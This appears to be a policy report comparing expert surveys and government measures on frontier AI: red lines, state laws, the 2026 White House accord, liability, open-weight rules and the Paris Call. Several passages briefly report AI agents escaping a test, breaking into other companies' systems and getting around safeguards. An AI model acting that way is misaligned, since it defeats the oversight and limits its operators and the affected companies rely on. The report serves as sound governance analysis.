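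The participants were divided on whether governments or companies should set red lines for automated research. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. The Beijing statement of 2024 contains such a line, but even interviewees who favored red lines saw problems with them.

One problem is deciding what limit to set. "AI must not improve itself" is easy to understand, but it is hard to measure because programmers already use AI to write the code for new AI. A test score is easy to measure, but a model could reach it without being dangerous, or fall short and still be dangerous. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete the limit becomes, the less it has to do with the risk people are worried about.

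Red lines are also hard to time. A former company researcher said that a line set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would be useless. Another participant expected AI to reach some near-term thresholds without much happening, which would make the rule look "pretty silly". One participant defended crude rules, describing a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since everyone can see what it requires and nobody has to rely on a company's judgment.

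Many of the skeptics preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research, or more disclosure to outsiders about models it uses only internally. Disclosure about internal models matters because half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that almost all participants favored transparency measures. In the body of the paper, they count five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked. Both findings could be true, since a person can want both transparency and fixed limits, but the count of five is a better measure of how many would choose transparency instead.

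The interviews also showed a gap between companies and universities. All the participants from frontier companies said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics had often thought about it much less, and one said that raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said they had watched earlier doubts about AI turn out to be wrong. More skeptical participants said that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Participants familiar with Chinese AI research reported widespread skepticism there too, although this evidence is secondhand.

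Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus. One person did the initial coding of the interviews alone, and an AI system sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place almost a year before *Pacing the Frontier*. They are most useful for explaining how the July request attracted so many signatures. A researcher who thinks self-improving AI is the greatest danger but has no faith in any particular red line can still ask governments to work on better tools.

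### What policy specialists have been asked

Most of this evidence comes from AI researchers and company staff, who know how fast the technology is moving but may not know whether a government could enforce a limit. No published survey appears to have asked AI policy specialists, as a separate group, whether companies should slow down now.

The closest evidence comes from the 2023 and 2024 surveys by Schuett and colleagues, which mixed policy specialists with other experts and mostly asked about slowing development under particular conditions. Respondents in 2023 strongly supported a pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appeared, but were less enthusiastic about slowing companies down before anything went wrong, for example by increasing training compute only gradually or avoiding jumps in capability. If specialists already worried about AGI had these reservations, policy experts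 in general may well have been less supportive still. But those answers are more than three years old, and the respondents had not seen AI agents do research or escape from a test.

Other panels that include policy experts have mostly dealt with forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters who are surveyed every month about how AI will develop. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 54 percent predicted that by 2035 dozens of states and other groups would be able to develop frontier AI, while 46 percent expected that ability to remain limited to a few. The number of developers affects whether a slowdown is practical, because an agreement among five companies is much easier to monitor than one among fifty. These forecasts don't show whether the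 experts would want such an agreement.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China on what the risks are and which methods would best address each one. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but says opinions will converge as the risks become more obvious. The survey would be more useful if it included policy specialists and reported their answers separately. It should also include questions about specific proposals, such as whether American companies should halve, for one year, the computing power they use for automated research. Respondents should answer that question twice, first assuming that Chinese companies do the same and then assuming that they don't.

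## Whether the measures should be required by law

Every statement in the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues was about what AGI labs should do. A respondent could agree that labs should hire outside auditors and still oppose a law requiring it, perhaps because the law might be out of date within a year or might suit large companies better than small ones.

Consider tests of whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's network. A company might run them under any of four arrangements:

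| Arrangement | What the company does | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary practice | Runs the tests because it chooses to | Probably nothing, and outsiders may never know |
| Published commitment | Promises in public to run them | Bad publicity, and possibly a legal case for deceiving customers |
| Legal duty to disclose | Publishes how it tests and reports serious incidents | A fine for failing to disclose, but not for testing badly |
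| Legal duty to pass an outside check | Satisfies an auditor or regulator | It can't release the model or has to withdraw it |

A published promise can have some legal force even if no AI law covers it. In 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House to test their systems and report publicly on the systems' capabilities and limitations. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the companies' test records would give the agency evidence. But it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise, and Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* criticized the 2023 promises as vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. The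 promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and Congress has still not agreed on any.

### The European policy Delphi

The most direct evidence on whether the measures should be required by law comes from the policy Delphi that Ojanen and colleagues published in December 2025. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds between April and June 2024. Ten worked at think tanks and other nonprofits, nine were academics, seven were EU policymakers, and only three came from industry.

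Unlike the researchers in an ordinary Delphi study, Ojanen and colleagues didn't ask panelists to revise their answers, because they wanted to map disagreements. They used the first round to find contentious issues, then wrote new questions about specific policies. They described the earlier results only in general terms, let new people join, and asked for reasons after every rating. Panelists therefore had little reason to side with the majority. The drawback is that the study can't show which disagreements would have remained after a discussion.

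Panelists rated some statements for probability and desirability in the first round, and mostly rated importance or agreement in the second. In the study, consensus is high when more than 80 percent of answers fall in two neighboring categories, medium when more than 70 percent do, and low when more than 60 percent do. One of the two categories can be "neutral", so "low consensus" may mean only that few panelists felt strongly.

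| Statement | Panelists' answers | Consensus reported |
|---|---|---|
| The EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation | 80% disagreed, 10% agreed | High |
| Authorities need enough resources to enforce the rules | 84% considered this important | High |
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 81% considered this likely, 86% undesirable | High |
| The EU should focus on updating existing laws, not on new AI laws | About 63% agreed, 16% disagreed | Low |
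| Governments will severely restrict larger models, including open-source ones, for safety | 48% considered this desirable, 24% undesirable | Low |
| The EU should regulate computing power and chips, not just uses of AI | 58% agreed, 21% disagreed | None |

The most important result here is that 80 percent of respondents opposed self-regulation. That is just short of the study's threshold for high consensus, but opponents still far outnumbered supporters. The percentages are consistent with 20 answers, with 16 people opposed and two in favor. One panelist cited Britain, where companies had promised testers early access to their models but, the panelist said, had not provided it.

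Only one person from industry answered in that round. If 12 more had joined and all had supported self-regulation, opposition would have dropped to half. The shortage of industry panelists therefore probably explains only part of the majority. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of panelists may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation.

The statement also combined technical standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, so a person who disagreed may have objected to only one of them. And someone can reject reliance on self-regulation without wanting a legal duty to pass an audit.

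The panel put more weight on enforcement than on the design of the law. Two thirds considered resources for enforcement "very important", a larger share than for any of the other five ways of keeping the rules up to date. Several panelists complained that the EU had enforced its data protection law weakly. In Hendrix's *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations blames harm to people living near a data center in Memphis on officials who cut short an existing permitting process. A legal duty to pass an audit could fail in the same way if nobody had the staff to read the audits.

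### Which practices have become law

Three American states now require by law some of the most popular practices in the 2023 survey. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the laws in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the audit requirement in Illinois.

| Practice | Closest statement in the 2023 survey | Legal duty |
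|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish a strategy for keeping systems safe (90% agreed) | California's SB 53, since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| Report serious incidents | Report safety incidents (96%) | California, within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours |
| Have an independent audit every year | Commission third-party governance audits (86%) | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 |

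The New York law covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. For a company just above the revenue limit, the maximum fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Fines for breaking the EU's AI rules can reach 3 percent of global turnover, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). For the same company, that would be about $15 million.

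The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual outside audit of the developer, but a company could release a model the day after one audit and not face another for almost a year. In 2023, 98 percent of respondents supported examining models before release, and none of the three laws appears to require it.

These laws are only indirect evidence that experts agree. Legislators answer to voters, most of whom think AI is developing too fast, so they would have had reason to act even if experts were divided. Legislators also need bills that can pass. Companies that already publish safety frameworks have less to lose from a disclosure law than from one that could stop a release, so disclosure may have become law first because it faced the least opposition. A failed bill is equally poor evidence that experts oppose a measure. OpenAI has worked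 to weaken or defeat bills that would require third-party audits, which specialists overwhelmingly support.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls would monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, among other things (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

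Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time". The accord provides for an outside check, but for now it imposes no legal duties. The California law does impose legal duties, though it doesn't provide for an outside check.

The best argument for the accord is speed. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, but the audits don't begin until 2028. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord in September are due to hire their auditors by December 31. The companies can also revise a voluntary standard quickly if it tests the wrong things. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord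 "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, disagrees. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026), he objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a serious weakness. If an auditor checks only whether a company's own controls work, a company with modest controls can pass more easily than one with ambitious controls. And a committee of the company's own board evaluates the results.

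In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler made a similar complaint about an earlier policy framework from the Trump administration. He argued that accountability would stay voluntary unless the government acted, and that "power does not regulate itself". Google and Meta, which both signed the accord, donate to Brookings, so any pressure from donors would probably have softened his criticism.

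The timetable adds to the concern about scope. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 the chairs of Trump's AI task force and the companies' leaders agreed on deadlines for four central goals. The companies are due to hire auditors in December, before the January deadlines for settling the control standards that the auditors will measure them against.

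Desai (2026), a professional auditor writing in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, warns that without rules for the profession, careful firms could lose business to careless ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules, which could exclude cheaper competitors. But specialists without that interest seem to share their concern. In the 2024 survey on thresholds by Schuett and colleagues, support for outside checks fell sharply when the auditors didn't need accreditation.

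Some critics want to build on voluntary schemes. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. AI companies proposed shared international standards in June 2026, and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society join the process and can enforce the results. Companies would then contribute their technical knowledge without having the final say.

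The accord's hardest test will come if, just before an important release, an auditor reports that a company's controls don't work. The company might delay the release anyway, as OpenAI did with a model in September. But a delay could be very expensive, and a competitor that ignored its own auditor would gain from the delay. So even a company that wants to be careful has a reason to prefer a law that binds everyone.

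### State laws or one federal rule

Experts who want a legal duty may still disagree about who should impose it. Congress has more than once considered pre-empting state AI rules, which means overriding them with a national law, but it remains deadlocked on federal legislation, according to Duball.

The case for one federal rule is that companies train a model once and offer it everywhere. If every state wrote its own rules, a company would have to follow 50 sets, and the strictest state's rules could in effect apply nationwide. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that state regulators lack.

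Defenders of state laws reply that no federal rule exists to replace them. Trump opposes federal legislation, and overriding state laws now would mean that most of these duties are not legally required anywhere in the country. States can also try different approaches. If the Illinois audits turn out to be useless, other states can learn from that without having required audits themselves.

The case for a single rule is weak for disclosure but strong for model approval. California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, but a company can obey both by reporting within 72 hours. Conflicts would be much more serious if models needed state approval, because one state could approve a model that another rejected.

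A federal law could also be narrow. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes limiting federal standards, at least at first, to cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI. Congress could override state rules on those three subjects and leave states to regulate matters such as chatbots and automated decisions, which Duball says are the focus of most state efforts.

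Neither the 2023 survey nor the European Delphi included a question about pre-emption, so neither can show which side most specialists would take. Experts' agreement on a practice also does little to settle which government should require it. House Speaker Mike Johnson has cited "elusive" consensus as one reason an earlier congressional report on AI is now obsolete.

### Approval before release

Supporters of pre-release approval by a public authority argue that other rules act too late. A fine or an annual audit can't undo an attack that a model has already made possible, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Governments already require approval for new medicines, and some members of the European panel suggested standards for AI like those of the US Food and Drug Administration.

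Opponents argue that a regulator can't approve models sensibly without reliable tests. The Singapore Consensus describes AI auditing as immature, and a regulator that relied on bad tests could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Approval could also protect large companies, which can afford long reviews, from smaller competitors, and it would miss dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally.

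Another objection is that politicians could abuse the power. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026), officials at the federal AI safety center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been reporting informally to a White House office. If such a center could block models, a president might use it to punish a company that had criticized the government. Supporters of approval would need to show how to prevent that, for instance by giving the regulator's leaders fixed terms and letting companies appeal to a court.

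For now, the US government has chosen a weaker option than a legal requirement. An executive order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models' cyber capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

Schuett and colleagues did not ask in 2023 whether the state should have to approve releases of powerful models, but 73% of their respondents agreed that a company should notify the state before such a release. That figure is a rough upper limit on support for approval, because anyone who wants the state to approve releases should also want it to know about them. Support for approval would probably have been lower, since some people who accept notification would surely refuse to give the state a veto. Opinion may have changed since then, because the survey came before AI agents had broken into other companies'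 systems.

### Liability

Liability rules determine who pays when AI causes harm. The best argument for strict rules is that the government doesn't need to know in advance which precautions work, because a company that has to pay for the damage its models do has a reason to find them itself. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the White House meeting that reducing AI's harms requires "robust legal liability", along with regulation and an end to the race between companies.

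Liability works less well for the largest harms. Suppose a $10 million precaution would remove a 1 percent chance of $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so the precaution is worth buying. But a company worth $500 million can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is only $5 million, so it would save money by skipping the precaution. Compulsory insurance could help, if an insurer were willing to cover such a loss.

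Liability can also conflict with other safety practices. Participants in the 2023 survey's workshop worried that a company's records of known risks could become evidence against it in court. A company that feared this might examine its models less closely. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting companies that report risks promptly and act on them.

Courts may have to settle some of these questions before legislators do. Anthropic has warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it isn't clear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. The plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in argue that the company can't avoid responsibility on the grounds that its AI acted autonomously. Duball reports that they rely partly on California's frontier AI law, so that law may affect who pays, even though it is mainly about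 transparency.

Experts seem to agree that the rules should be clearer, but not on what they should require. IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability* summarizes comments submitted to a US government agency around 2023. Almost all commenters wanted regulators to explain which responsibilities fall to companies that develop, sell and use AI, but they disagreed on the specifics. On liability, Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*, based on advice from a committee that included people from Google, Microsoft, Apple and several civil society groups, recommends only a deeper understanding of liability frameworks and the need for them. It also calls for better public reporting but takes no position on pre-emption, pre-release approval or open-weight models.

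When the European panel chose and ranked the three most important gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten, only two of 22 panelists picked unclear liability between the providers and users of general-purpose AI. The European Commission had already proposed a directive on AI liability, and panelists may have expected it to fill the gap. In the second round, respondents still considered such a law an important addition, though most preferred to concentrate on updating existing legislation.

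### Restrictions on open-weight models

A law could forbid companies to publish a model's parameters unless they can show that it is safe to do so. The argument for such a law is that a mistake would be permanent. A company that offers a model through its own website can fix a flaw or cut off a dangerous user, but it loses that control once people download the model. Users can also retrain the downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

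Opponents of restricting open models say that these models let researchers study AI without a company's permission and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. A national law also can't stop a developer in another country from publishing a similar model. It could leave American or European users dependent on foreign models while doing little to stop criminals, who would download those models too. The objection about foreign models is much weaker if the restricted model is far ahead of every open alternative, because the law would at least delay access to its capabilities.

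Most of the specialists surveyed in 2023 opposed open-sourcing powerful models unless the models were shown to be safe, but most of the AI researchers in the 2024 University College London survey wanted advanced models to be open source. The specialists were judging a company practice, though, rather than a law.

Ojanen and colleagues came closer to the legal question, but they combined open and closed models in one statement. Just under half of the panel thought it desirable for governments to severely restrict the development and deployment of increasingly capable models, including open-source ones, while about 14 percent thought this likely. In the second round, panelists also leaned slightly toward more EU investment in open-source AI, averaging 3.53 out of 5. A person could consistently want public money for most open models and a ban on publishing the most dangerous ones. Researchers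 would need to describe a specific dangerous capability and ask experts whether the law should forbid publishing models that have it to find out how many hold both views.

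## Whether foreign policy and security experts share these priorities

Most of the people who would negotiate an international agreement on frontier AI, or decide whether a model may control a weapon, work in diplomacy, defense and intelligence. If only AI safety specialists want testing, outside audits and incident reporting, these officials may ignore those measures or trade them away for something they value more. Two American surveys from 2026 give some idea of what foreign policy and security experts think.

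### The security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Eighty-seven percent serve or have served in the US government, and the group includes former under secretaries and retired generals.

The survey respondents were more involved in AI policy than their job titles suggest. More than 93 percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. The think tank recruited them through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It acknowledges that this probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The results are a fair guide to the views of security officials who already think about AI, but a poor one to those of a typical general or ambassador.

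The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. It also organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause and employed three of the people who wrote the 2024 survey on systemic risks, so the newer survey is not a fully independent check on the earlier results. The think tank wrote the questions with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute and others.

### Red lines

Respondents agreed most about nuclear weapons. The table shows the share who backed each red line for preventing escalation or large-scale harm.

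| Red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| AI does not start military actions that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| AI does not conduct cyber operations autonomously | 67% |
| AI does not escalate operations autonomously | 65% |
| AI does not use lethal force without human authorization | 56% |
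| Governments do not use AI for mass surveillance | 52% |

The think tank invited 350 people, so even 96 percent of those who answered is less than a third of those invited. This low share matters little for this question, because most of the others are unlikely to want a computer to decide on a nuclear strike.

But the agreement requires little change from the US government, which already keeps launch decisions away from AI. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a senator's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

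Support was much lower for limits on weapons that armed forces might want to use. Respondents ranked fully autonomous lethal systems second among the risks of military AI, yet only 56 percent proposed a red line against lethal force without human authorization. The figure for mass surveillance may be low partly because the question concerned escalation, and someone who opposes surveillance on privacy grounds might not connect the two.

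Agreement also weakened when respondents considered how to put a principle into practice. Forty-two people, mostly specialists in defense or weapons of mass destruction, answered an optional section on nuclear weapons. Of them, 72 percent wanted arms control to include confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about AI in nuclear command systems, while 62 percent wanted it to ban specific uses of AI.

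None of these red lines covers how a company develops or releases a frontier model, so a person could insist on human control of nuclear weapons and still oppose every practice in the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues.

### How much risk is acceptable

Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Twenty-six percent put it at 10 percent or higher. Respondents then said how large a chance of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

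They disagreed widely about the second question. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1 percent, while 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would accept a chance of at least 20 percent. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

The headline result combines the two questions: 61 percent put the risk at or above the level they found acceptable. However, only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

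| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | People | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The 61 percent is therefore 34 people, or 31 percent of all respondents. The middle row is also hard to interpret because the answers were ranges. Someone who thought the risk was 1 percent and would accept 4 percent could have chosen "one percent to under five percent" both times, and would count as being at their limit.

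The think tank describes the result more strongly than the data support. In one passage of the full report, it claims that most experts think the risk already exceeds their personal threshold, but only 25 of the 56 do. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) attributes the 61 percent to "a majority of national security experts" without mentioning how few people the figure covers.

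The press release also misdescribes the result on loss of control. According to the release, 33 percent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. In the full report, 33 percent is the median estimate of the probability that this will happen. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent.

### Testing, law and arms control

The survey's policy chapter comes closer than estimates of risk do to showing which measures respondents support. Respondents rated several ways of reducing catastrophic risk from 1 (not effective) to 5 (highly effective). Model testing and evaluation scored highest, with 74 percent rating it 4 or 5, followed by technical safeguards at 69 percent. Monitoring and reporting also scored well. The chapter's summary gives 79 and 74 percent for the top two approaches, possibly because it leaves out people who were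 unsure.

This suggests that security practitioners share the specialists' confidence in testing. But the description of testing left out who would do it, so tests by the company itself, a government laboratory or a third-party auditor could all qualify. Some respondents complained in written comments that the government can't check AI systems for itself and has to trust the companies that sell them. That is a good argument for independent evaluation, although they were mostly thinking of systems the government might use, not every model a company releases.

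The evidence on legal requirements comes from the 42 people who answered the section on cybersecurity. In the press release, 93 percent of them favored "mandatory regulations". They had actually chosen among several approaches to regulation:

| Most effective approach to cyber risks from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Basic federal rules combined with rules for each sector | 36% |
| Standards for each sector | 31% |
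| Mandatory federal requirements across all sectors | 26% |

The 93 percent is the total of these rows. Only the last option was explicitly mandatory and federal, and it was the least popular of the three. The respondents therefore agreed that some standard would help but disagreed on its form.

Sixty-one percent of the full panel thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10 percent were opposed, and 17 percent were uncertain. Most of the rest gave conditional support. Some doubted that anyone could enforce such agreements, and others wanted non-binding norms first. Yet international coordination came last among the ways of reducing catastrophic risk, with 44 percent rating it effective. An official might reasonably support negotiations that will probably fail, because success would be so valuable.

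The practitioners were divided on whether to prioritize speed or safety. Thirty-eight percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety, and 29 percent leaned toward speed. Only 10 percent, when asked to choose among four combinations of generality and autonomy, would prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Frontier companies are putting a great deal of effort into AI agents of this kind, so their priorities may conflict with those of the practitioners, though the other 90 percent would not necessarily restrict such systems by law.

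The written answers in the policy chapter were about AI's benefits, and more than half of those who answered named health or medicine. People who want safeguards may therefore also want the technology to advance.

The practitioners seem to share AI specialists' concern about deliberate misuse. It was the practitioners' top threat, and experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern. Among the 25 practitioners who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 70 percent thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of bioweapons or would within three years.

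People who know more biology may be less sure than the security practitioners surveyed. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised by how much the respondents agreed. She hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Security officials spend more time thinking about hostile intent, but they may underestimate how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen.

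### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American membership organization and think tank, surveyed a group further from AI policy. Invitations went to CFR's own members and to members of an international network of foreign policy institutes, according to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, which doesn't give the number of people invited. CFR received 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026, of which 237 were complete. Thirty-nine percent of respondents rated their knowledge of AI's technical development at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 73 percent for international relations.

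CFR's questionnaire for foreign policy and security experts, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked for predictions but did not ask which measures governments should adopt. It therefore doesn't show whether support for governance measures extends well beyond AI specialists. Respondents used a slider to predict international AI governance in 2035. The scale ran from all major countries following common, enforceable rules to each major country having its own competing framework.

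More than 80 percent placed the slider closer to fragmentation. Only 5 percent thought that regulators, courts and other domestic institutions would have kept pace with AI by 2035.

As with the European panel's answers on citizen participation, a pessimistic forecast doesn't show that an expert opposes the policy. A diplomat who wants a binding treaty on frontier AI and one who thinks it would be a disaster may set the slider to the same point if both expect rivalry between the United States and China to prevent it.

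In CFR's shorter summary of the results, Brandt and Segal blur this distinction by presenting predictions about 2035 as a judgment on governance today, under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing". They also report that more than 70 percent considered a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. But respondents rated how much each of seven events would affect governance if it happened, and did not choose the most likely one. A respondent could think that an accident would lead to common rules even if they believed that no such accident would occur.

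### When an average hides a split

The CFR survey answers on governance formed one broad cluster. On a scale where 100 means fully coherent, the mean was 32 and the median 29, so either number fairly represents what a typical respondent expected.

The other slider produced the 46 to 54 percent split over whether the ability to build frontier AI would stay with two or three developers or spread to dozens by 2035. Only 10 percent of respondents placed it between 40 and 60, so most were fairly far from the middle.

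Suppose that 46 out of 100 experts answer 20 and 54 answer 80:

mean = (46 × 20 + 54 × 80) / 100 = 52.4

The mean answer was a moderate number of frontier developers, but none of the experts expected that outcome, so a government that planned for it based on the mean alone would be misreading their advice.

The narrow majority expecting wide distribution also depended on respondents' ages, and a younger panel could have produced a majority expecting concentration. Of those who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older. In this group, 32 percent expected concentration, compared with about 57 percent of respondents aged 35 to 64.

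### What governments have agreed

Governments have started to endorse some of the measures that AI specialists support, though usually in softer terms. On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The table compares its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), with similar practices in the 2023 survey.

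| Practice in the 2023 survey | Agreed in 2023 | Closest promise in the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits | 98% | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Report safety incidents | 96% | Signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 92% | Developers have ways to shut down models they control, including during training |
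| Publish results of outside scrutiny | 89% | Signatories publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format |

The promise on shutdowns is the most concrete, and it covers both training and internal use, which many rules about releases do not. But the signatories did not agree on when a developer should use shutdown mechanisms. They saw value in strengthening existing arrangements for reporting incidents, but set no deadline for reports and left open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

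The promise on outside evaluation is also qualified. In one passage the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, supported by independent third-party evaluation. The developers' own promise adds "where appropriate" and makes evaluation depend on existing practices, so a company could quote that promise to explain why it had declined an audit.

The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, and that the French Center for AI Safety, which helped launch the call for red lines, thought the declaration lacked teeth.

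Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and leaves the declaration open to new endorsements. The Dutch list from the next day has nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies. The texts differ too, with verification among the urgent tasks in the Dutch version and the one on the French president's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian version.

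Many governments had already asked for more than the Paris Call does. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards in tests. The Paris Call also needed signatures from companies that would have to undergo the testing, which may explain its softer language.

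Talks between the United States and China could matter more than either text. CFR asked respondents what would most likely lead to a binding international framework if one emerged by 2035, and they chose a US–China agreement more often than any other option. In September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

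Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

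The reported agreement is closer to the security practitioners' red lines than to the company practices in the 2023 survey. It is still looser than the most popular red line, since 96 percent of the practitioners wanted humans to make the decision on nuclear use. The agreement requires only that humans be involved, which could mean giving a person thirty seconds to approve an AI's recommendation.

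### Experts in China and poorer countries

The main surveys of experts on AI governance include few people from China or from poorer countries. All 111 security practitioners surveyed were based in the United States. In the CFR survey, 84 percent of those who gave a location were in North America, and 3 percent, or about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for less than 1 percent, or at most two people. Even the more international Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues drew most of its panel from Europe and North America.

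Sixty-four percent of CFR's respondents thought poorer countries would benefit meaningfully from AI only if companies fundamentally changed how they build it, moving toward models that use less data, energy and computing power. That may be right, but the prediction comes mostly from North Americans, and experts in Kenya or Indonesia might know of possibilities they overlooked.

They might also have different governance priorities. Before the 2026 global dialogue on AI, governments were the only participants whose top priority was help with the skills and infrastructure needed to use or oversee AI. An expert in a country with no AI safety institute could support third-party audits and still put training local evaluators first. Sierra Leone's support for the Paris Call shows that such a government can endorse frontier safety measures, but it doesn't show where those measures rank among the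 government's priorities.

The gap for China is especially important because any agreement to limit frontier AI would probably need China's support. Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint texts at meetings, naming specific prohibitions, but people who attend such meetings may be unusually willing to cooperate. Their signatures don't show what Chinese security officials or foreign policy scholars think.

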